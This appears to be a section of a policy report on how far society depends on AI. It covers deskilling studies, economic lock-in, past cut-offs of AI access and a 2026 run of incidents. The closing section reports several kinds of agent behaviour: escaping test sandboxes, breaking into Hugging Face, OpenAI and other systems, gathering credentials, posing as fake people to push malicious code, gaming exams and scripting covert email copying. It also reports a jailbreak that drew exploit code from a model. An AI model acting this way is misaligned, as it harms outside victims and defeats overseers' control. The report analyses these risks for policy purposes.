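The best-known evidence that AI erodes existing skills comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI, found only one study. In it, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using such software for some procedures. The review reports that in colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop.

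A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of cases before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then found one in 36.3% of cases without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate.

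The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a modest loss would fit both. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegians, they fell by 7%, with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

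Experiments with students and programmers mostly test whether AI stops people from learning in the first place. In a study of about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them unrestricted use of GPT-4 while practising maths. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), those students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a tutoring version designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. It also describes Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers using AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, but states that such results do not establish lasting skill loss.

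Even a few minutes of help from AI can affect what people do next. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 585 adults a set of fraction problems. About half could use AI until it was removed without warning for the last three problems. Those who had used AI solved 71% of these three, compared with 77% in the control group. Among the AI users, the 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. The AI group's lower score seems more likely to come from a loss of patience than a loss of skill, since people are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes.

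The harm from failing to learn could still become serious over a career. If junior staff learn less, an organisation keeps its ability to work without AI only until the senior staff retire. Its managers might not notice, because results obtained with AI make the people who use it look more skilled than they are. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a puzzle experiment that people's scores with AI systematically overestimated how well they then did alone.

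### The disadvantage of stopping alone

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns and Lock-in by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology that becomes more useful as more people adopt it can keep its users even when a better one exists. Suppose that one tool is worth 8 to a user and a rival 10, and that each existing user adds 0.01 to a tool's value. If the worse tool happens to attract 300 users before the rival has any, a newcomer gets 11 from it and only 10 from the rival. The newcomer therefore chooses the worse tool, which makes it more attractive to the next person. The 300 users would each get 13 if they switched together, but anyone who switched alone would get only about 10.

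Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who hand work to AI without checking it. The value of doing so is U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n, where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, and r is the benefit each extra user brings to the others. Arthur's model assumes that a technology's own quality stays the same as adoption grows, but in Hila's, P falls once n passes a certain level, because undetected errors pile up and people lose the ability to spot them. Delegating may still look attractive because C is so low and many others are doing it.

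Hila compares the outcome to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. If two teams build on each other's reports and both check the AI's work, each gains 3. If only one checks, the careless team gains 4 and the careful team gains 1, because it does the extra work and still inherits the other's mistakes. If neither checks, each gains 2. Both teams will skip the checks and end up with 2 instead of 3. Across a profession, careful workers come under pressure to delegate to AI because they cannot match the others' speed.

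The equation describes only the people who delegate, so the dilemma depends on the further assumption that their errors also harm those who check. An extra user makes delegating more attractive only while r is greater than the resulting fall in P divided by C. If quality drops faster than that, each new user makes delegating less attractive, and enough bad results could drive people away. Hila accepts that the lock-in may be temporary for this reason. The paper is entirely theoretical and gives no estimates of r or P that would show which effect is stronger.

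Hila proposes group norms about checking and, for larger groups, disclosure rules, audits and penalties for carelessness. This kind of lock-in is a strong reason to doubt that firms will give up AI one at a time, but a weaker reason to think a general shutdown would be too damaging to carry out, because a shutdown that covered everybody would remove the competitive pressure.

### Building around today's models

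A firm can use AI without committing itself to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a pilot and waiting as choices for a firm while AI is improving. Full deployment pays off immediately, but the firm cannot recover the money it spends. It also captures only part of any later improvement, because it has built its software, data and controls around today's models. A pilot costs little and earns nothing at first, but the firm learns how to use AI. Waiting is free, but the firm learns nothing. After a pilot or a wait, the firm can look at the next generation of models before deciding whether to deploy. Economists call this a *real option*, and it is valuable because the firm can still choose not to deploy.

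In Tewari's main example, deployment costs 2 units, a pilot costs 0.12, and the firm expects AI to become 1.8 times as good. If the firm's system would capture only 20% of that improvement, deploying now is worth −0.10, waiting is worth 0.01, and a pilot is worth 0.12, so the firm should run a pilot. If the system would capture 80%, deploying is worth 0.36, and the firm should deploy. Under Tewari's formula, the better choice switches from a pilot to deployment at about 48%.

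Faster progress can make firms more hesitant to commit. If the firm expects AI to become 2.4 times as good, the pilot's value rises to 0.73, but deploying a system that captures 20% of the improvement is still worth only 0.02. Greater uncertainty about future models has a similar effect because it makes being able to decide later more valuable but does not make deploying now more valuable. Better models might therefore lead more firms to use AI while delaying the deep integration that would make them dependent on it.

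A firm running only a pilot still has its old way of working, so it can abandon AI and lose little more than the cost of the pilot. Once it has deployed, it has spent the money, and moving to another design means paying much of the cost again. Tewari recommends modular systems, in which a firm can replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. Such systems would make it cheaper to withdraw one model or one company's models, but they could make it more costly to withdraw all frontier models, since by Tewari's reasoning modularity encourages firms to deploy earlier.

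This model uses illustrative numbers and leaves out competition, which Tewari concedes would push firms to deploy sooner. Tewari also works for a firm that invests in AI companies. Surveys find many firms at an experimental stage, but as Tewari points out, a firm with many pilots may be learning carefully or failing to decide. No data yet show how often firms abandon pilots or how much of a full deployment they can undo.

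### Money that depends on AI's growth

A shutdown would also hurt people who never use AI, through their savings, jobs or bank. This *investment exposure* is different from dependence, because investors who had paid for data centres would lose their money even if AI turned out to be useless and nobody depended on it. Both would make a government more reluctant to order a shutdown.

Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Much of the wider expansion is funded by debt. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, citing the Federal Reserve's November financial stability review, reports that borrowers had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October. Such borrowing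 makes up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% three years ago.

Companies have also promised money through guarantees, energy contracts and leases on unfinished data centres, which do not yet appear as debt. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said these promises could exceed $3 trillion for the seven largest AI companies, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and electricity utilities, though not all of it depends on AI. Some chipmakers and cloud companies invest in smaller AI firms, which spend the money on the investors' chips and computing services. If the smaller firms lost their customers in a shutdown, the investors would lose both their investment and their sales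 to those firms.

AI investment adds less to economic growth than the amount spent suggests. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates that it added 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2025. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 points from that figure, according to analysts cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Statisticians count an imported chip as investment, then subtract it as an import because it wasn't produced in America. If companies stopped buying such chips, investment would plunge but domestic output would fall much less. Companies also imported some of the third-quarter equipment early to try to avoid a tariff due in December.

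Falling share prices might do more damage. *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a 2025 estimate by the economist Gita Gopinath that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion of foreign investors' wealth. About 62% of Americans own shares. Her figures describe a general crash, but a shutdown might cause a smaller one if investors expected it to be brief or narrow.

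Some economists think fears about this spending are exaggerated. In Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026), Jessica Wachter of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic proves that customers will pay for what the data centres produce. This is a good reason to doubt that the boom will collapse by itself, but it doesn't apply to a shutdown, which would stop the revenue.

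Investment exposure can shrink without any intervention if new spending pauses, because AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years and borrowers gradually repay their loans. Morningstar projects a slowdown in 2027, but the stock analysts whose forecasts Mint collected expect spending by major data-centre operators to pass $1 trillion that year. Regulators can also limit who bears the losses. Some American states are working on exit fees for data centres that close before their electricity contracts end, so that households do not pay for unused power lines. The debts and commitments are well documented, but no government has tested what a shutdown would do to them.

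Whether a restriction on AI harms users or investors more depends on what it restricts. Withdrawing one model could disrupt the firms that rely on it but would barely affect investment, because its maker could run other models on the same chips. A ban on training new models would spare current users, but companies would lose much of their reason to build the next generation of data centres, and lenders would have to reconsider loans made on the assumption that those centres would be full.

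## What has happened when access to AI was cut off?

Cutting off one AI product has so far done little measurable harm, mostly because people could switch to something else. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models for 19 days, and the Pentagon spent much of that year removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems. Researchers in South Korea asked ten frequent users of language models to go without them for four days.

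These cases come closest to measuring dependence directly, because people actually lost access rather than predicting how they would cope. But none of the four tested a shutdown of all frontier models, let alone all AI. In the three government cases, other AI tools stayed available and some users could evade the ban, so the losses were mainly the time and trouble of moving to a substitute. The South Korean participants gave up every language model, but everyone around them still had access.

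### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which was then four months old. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the model. OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns.

Because the ban was sudden and covered only one country, economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere. They used public activity records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in Italy with the change in other countries over the same days. If activity fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in France in the week before Easter, they would attribute only the extra 6 percentage points to the ban.

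Three weeks after the ban began, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers had fallen by about 50% on the first two working days and then recovered. The 50% figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and it measures only how often they published a *release*, a finished version of a program for others to download. On an average day 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly. The ban had no significant effect on any measure for users who listed no organisation.

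Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore made eight comparisons for those two days and found a significant effect in one. If the ban had done nothing and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still appear significant by chance about a third of the time.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italians' output, except that Italians became less likely to close an *issue* (a logged bug or request). The chance of closing one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

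Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about two percentage points more likely to produce anything on a given day, compared with an average of 23%, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. The evidence is stronger for the rise in quality than for the rise in output. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that inexperienced programmers had been losing time on wrong answers they could not recognise as wrong, though they accept that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

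*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks (eight before the ban, four during it and four after). It measured productivity by counting the projects users started, the changes they made to code and the changes they proposed to projects, and compared Italians with similar users abroad. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Novices' output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this result is less certain.

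| Study | Users | Period | Main measure | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Two working days before, two after it began | Whether a user published a release that day | Down about 50% for users with an organisation, no significant change in total activity |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days before, four after it began | Whether a user did any productive work that day | No significant change overall, up about 8% for less experienced users |
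| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Number of contributions a week | Down 6.4% overall, down 15.2% for novices |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the studies. They argue that software moves through cycles of design, coding and testing, so a study of a few days may miss the effects. But their own weekly figures show a drop of 7.9% in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect. Study length therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement.

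The choice of measure may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main results measure only whether a user did any productive work on a given day, so a programmer who made three changes instead of ten would look unaffected. Bonabi and colleagues counted every change, which would show that drop but gives more weight to the busiest users. This explanation is incomplete, however, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they use counts.

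The studies also define inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced users included everyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, so some had been on the site for six years. Bonabi and colleagues' novices were the newest quarter of users. This difference doesn't resolve the conflict between the findings. It might if ChatGPT helped beginners but slowed down people with a few years' experience, but Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change in output among users of intermediate experience.

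The two teams even disagree about what Italians could switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, were still accessible. But according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard did not reach the European Union until July 2023, and Claude did not reach Europe until May 2024. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. We would expect this difference if some people had switched to Copilot, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

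Some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. If people got around the ban, it would look less harmful than a complete loss of access.

If Bonabi and colleagues are right, losing convenient access to one chatbot reduced programmers' output on public projects by about 6%. This is a poor guide to the effect of a similar ban now. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so few people could have forgotten how to program without it, and few employers could have dismissed staff because of it. The studies also cover only programmers' public work, so they provide no evidence about hospitals, banks or private company software.

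### Four days without language models

Records of code show whether people produced less, but not how they coped. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking ten frequent users in South Korea to work for four consecutive days without any language model. Six were students, and the others were a junior software developer, a content creator, a DJ and a private English teacher. They filled in an online diary at least five times a day, recording moments when they wanted to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

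The participants kept working, but many worked more slowly or accepted lower standards. Web searches felt laborious, and people often found they had underestimated how much time the models had been saving them. The English teacher changed her schedule or worked overtime. A graduate student who normally asked ChatGPT to correct her emails to her professor decided her English did not have to be perfect. Others abandoned tasks or put them off until the study was over. Many were reluctant to ask others for help because they did not want to be a burden, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

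Working alone also had benefits. Participants understood their work more clearly when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt the results were their own. All of them believed using language models had held back their skills, and the junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". This fits the concern about skill erosion, but the study did not test anyone's skills.

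The delays make it hard to predict the effects of a longer withdrawal. Putting off a task for four days may do almost no harm, but putting it off for a year could mean never doing it. People might also adapt. One participant expected that after a year without language models, people would discuss their work with one another more. The study did not measure output, so it cannot show whether the loss was shrinking or growing by the fourth day.

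The choice of participants could bias the results in either direction. Oh and colleagues recruited people who relied heavily on language models, so they probably lost more by going without them than a typical worker would. But one student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People facing a real shutdown could not choose a convenient week. Participants also felt at a disadvantage because others were still using AI, which would not be the case in a general shutdown.

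### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched off both versions for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

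The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that other companies had also warned the department about jailbreaks.

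Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

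Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the danger. But if its tests were sound, the jailbreak was a weak warning sign, because models that the government left in use could do the same task as Fable 5.

Others objected to the way the government had acted. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls for a predictable process and warns that ad hoc decisions can delay innovation and erode public trust. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as America and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

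The immediate disruption to customers was limited. am.ee reports that open sessions with Fable 5 ended in errors and that software sending requests to it stopped getting answers. New sessions ran on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available to the public. Anthropic's other models kept running, and customers could switch to rival companies.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to reports cited by Engadget. It kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to a second Fortune article (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according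 to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

Some of the disruption outlasted the suspension. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that days after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had become worse, with more restrictions on coding and basic biology questions.

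The suspension also let researchers measure how much people lose when they have to use the next best model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 GitHub users who had worked with Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. It identified them by the labels that Anthropic's coding tool can add to each proposed change to a program, showing which model helped write it. The Fable 5 users switched almost at once. Fable 5 appeared on 82% of their labelled proposals before the suspension and on fewer than 1% during it, when 75% were labelled Opus 4.8.

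Fable 5 solved 80.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, while Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. Yet Hua found little sign of this difference in real work. The share of proposed changes that made it into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a plausible range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers also didn't slow down during the suspension. Counting all their proposals, labelled or not, they averaged 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

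Hua found much the same when developers moved to newer models by choice. Across five upgrades in 2026, the share of changes accepted within a week moved by −0.9 points (plausible range −1.9 to +0.2). Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. If so, withdrawing only the newest model would do little harm to most developers, at least until they began giving it work that older models could not do.

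However, this measure of success could miss important losses. About 93% of the developers' proposals had gone through even before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 proposals, 95% had been accepted by the same developers who wrote them, so acceptance shows that developers were satisfied with their own code, which may still have been poor. The measure would also miss any longer hours that developers worked to keep up. Only about 7% of the proposals made during the suspension carried a Claude label, so Hua could not tell which AI tool, if any, developers had used for the rest.

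Many developers did not go straight back to Fable 5. In the two weeks after it returned, it appeared on only 27% of their labelled proposals. Some may have decided Opus 4.8 was good enough. But Anthropic initially let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and had released another model, Sonnet 5, the day before Fable 5 returned. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that an interruption reduces later reliance.

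The suspension shows that a government can act on disputed evidence within days when doing so disrupts few users. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have built core operations around it. Restricting a model before its general release disrupts users even less, because almost nobody can depend on it yet. The government took this approach with OpenAI's new GPT-5.6, asking the company to limit it to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

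This case doesn't show that the government would accept a more disruptive shutdown on similar evidence. The order formally covered only foreign nationals, so officials may not have intended to cut off Americans. They were also worried about people misusing the model, not about the model pursuing its own aims.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon took much longer to give up Claude than Hua's developers did to give up Fable 5. Anthropic had refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the label to February 2026, though accounts of the date differ. The order to remove Claude came in March.

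The order set a limit of 180 days and allowed exemptions. Even if the department issued it on the last day of March, the deadline was in late September. The department finished in October, so the removal took at least six months. During that period, American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran.

Some of this delay reflects a lack of urgency. The department was in a dispute over terms of use and had not found a dangerous fault, so it could keep running Claude while it prepared replacements. Exemptions also eased the pressure to switch quickly. But switching is harder for an army than for a programmer, who can often select another model from a menu. Engineers may have to adapt a military system built around one model, test it and have it recertified before anyone can rely on the replacement.

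The six months therefore measure an orderly replacement, not how quickly the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude. They also don't measure how much military capability the Pentagon would have lost in an abrupt withdrawal. If the Pentagon had discovered that Claude was misaligned, it would have had to either leave a dangerous model in its systems for months or remove it before the substitutes were ready.

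## How quickly are warning signs building up?

In the second half of 2026, AI companies disclosed month after month that their models had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. The best-documented incidents happened during tests and did little lasting damage, and most had a plausible innocent explanation. Warning signs are therefore building up quickly, but each is limited evidence of danger, and many share causes.

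### From artificial tests to serious harm

A warning sign is strong when it would be hard to explain if AI were safe. Artificial tests give the weakest signs by this standard. Tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, can produce behaviour that may never occur in real use, according to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). A dangerous model might also behave well during testing, since models can change their behaviour to suit the context, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

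Tests in which a model deals with real software or real people give stronger signs. Incidents with outside victims are stronger still, because nobody can dismiss them as contrived. The strongest sign would be serious harm, such as many deaths caused by a misaligned system, but it would come too late to prevent the first disaster.

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), uses a similar five-level scale that starts at 0. Level 1 means signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in live systems, or several research findings that point to the same problem. In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2.

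### What happened between July and December 2026

The most serious of the three involved agents built on OpenAI models, mainly a research model that the company never meant to release. They were taking a cybersecurity exam in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out and looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a cluster of research computers there.

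Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no sign of tampering with the models the public uses. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and admitted this publicly the next day.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One noted in its written reasoning that doing so was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. Most of the agents already had the right answers but kept going because they wrongly believed that the exam also checked how they had found the answers. OpenAI blames the attack on the agents' cheating, persistence with tasks that may have been impossible, unauthorised communication and readiness to adopt one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exam's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents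 discussed with one another.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It is strong evidence that models will break rules and harm outsiders to get a better score, but weaker evidence that they have lasting aims of their own, since the attacks began as an attempt to pass an exam. Some agents, however, stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This behavior is closer to what people fear from misaligned AI, because a system could use such access for almost any aim.

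The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. In the worst case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

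Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open, so the models had not escaped. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, and Semafor called them less dramatic than OpenAI's. The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but then reasoned that the targets were not real. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic sees a hint of improvement in this but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

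The third incident came from a government test. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* notes that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and ended the runs within an hour of noticing the actions, and that the developers had switched off some safeguards.

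Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reviewed this test and found Mythos 5 "very difficult to shift" from the attack once it had begun, even after Anthropic told the model it was dealing with real people. A false belief that it was in a simulation cannot fully explain the model's behavior. Anthropic said its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

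Disclosures continued through the autumn. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed six more incidents on 16 September. A week later, according to *AI Round-Up* (Fladgate, 2026), the Australian prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics portal without authorisation in June. *AI Round-Up* also reports that on 20 September an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its small model Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while trying out tasks on random websites.

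OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on 16 October and rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 18 November, OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI is unsure why it wrote them. On 2 December, AISI researchers reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

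None of these incidents caused serious harm, but AI may already have contributed to deaths in other ways. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists reports linking it to suicides and to a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* cites a CNN report that a US military AI system produced a false nuclear alert about a Chinese ship, and that aircraft took off before officials noticed the mistake. These reports concern bad advice, errors and human decisions, so they give good reasons to be careful with AI but little evidence about whether it pursues aims that nobody intended.

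### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. It recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. RockCyber reports a 56.4% increase from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The annual count has grown by about 55% a year since 2023, enough to double in 19 months.

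Most of that growth could come from wider use of AI. The number of incidents rose by a factor of 2.4 from 2023 to 2025, and over roughly the same period the share of American firms using AI rose by a factor of 2.7, from 3.7% to about 10%. The comparison is rough, because many incidents involve criminals or teenagers rather than firms, and the database covers the whole world. But it gives no sign that AI became more dangerous per user.

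Counts also depend on who is looking. Volunteers and editors find cases mainly in English-language media, and they keep adding old ones, so the totals for past years change. Atherton reports that the database gained 148 records between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched the local press there. Only 11 fall into the category that covers AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Comparing these two counts doesn't show which problem is more dangerous. The new records also exclude the July break-ins, which the editors had not processed by the cutoff.

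The database mixes very different dangers. TIME found that reports of malicious use, especially for scams and disinformation, had grown most, rising eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Malicious use is still increasing, and Britain's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Malicious use is a serious problem, but it would exist even if every model did exactly what its user wanted.

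The OECD runs a larger, automated count, which reached 435 incidents in January 2026. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it to study which risks the media cover, and coverage can rise because of greater public interest as well as more harm. Asking organisations directly avoids some of this bias. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

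The most relevant count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects public reports of AI systems that deceive users, ignore instructions or escape control. It found more than 300 in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The rise looks less steep over a longer period. Hindustan Times gives the rate as 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August and 10.5 a day at the earlier peak in March, so the new record was only 8% higher. Reports had fallen sharply in between. July's news may also have led more people to report things they would once have ignored.

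### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes an evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long, which is harder to resolve for some risks than for others. The report, as quoted by barnoldlaw (2026), covers some risks that already cause documented harm and others that are uncertain but could be severe. The dilemma is mild for the first kind. If chatbots give bad medical advice, a government that waits a year will have many cases to study and can then fix the problem. The dilemma is much harder for a severe risk that doesn't cause smaller harms first, because the first conclusive evidence could be the disaster itself. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* frames the policymaker's problem as how much evidence to require before acting.

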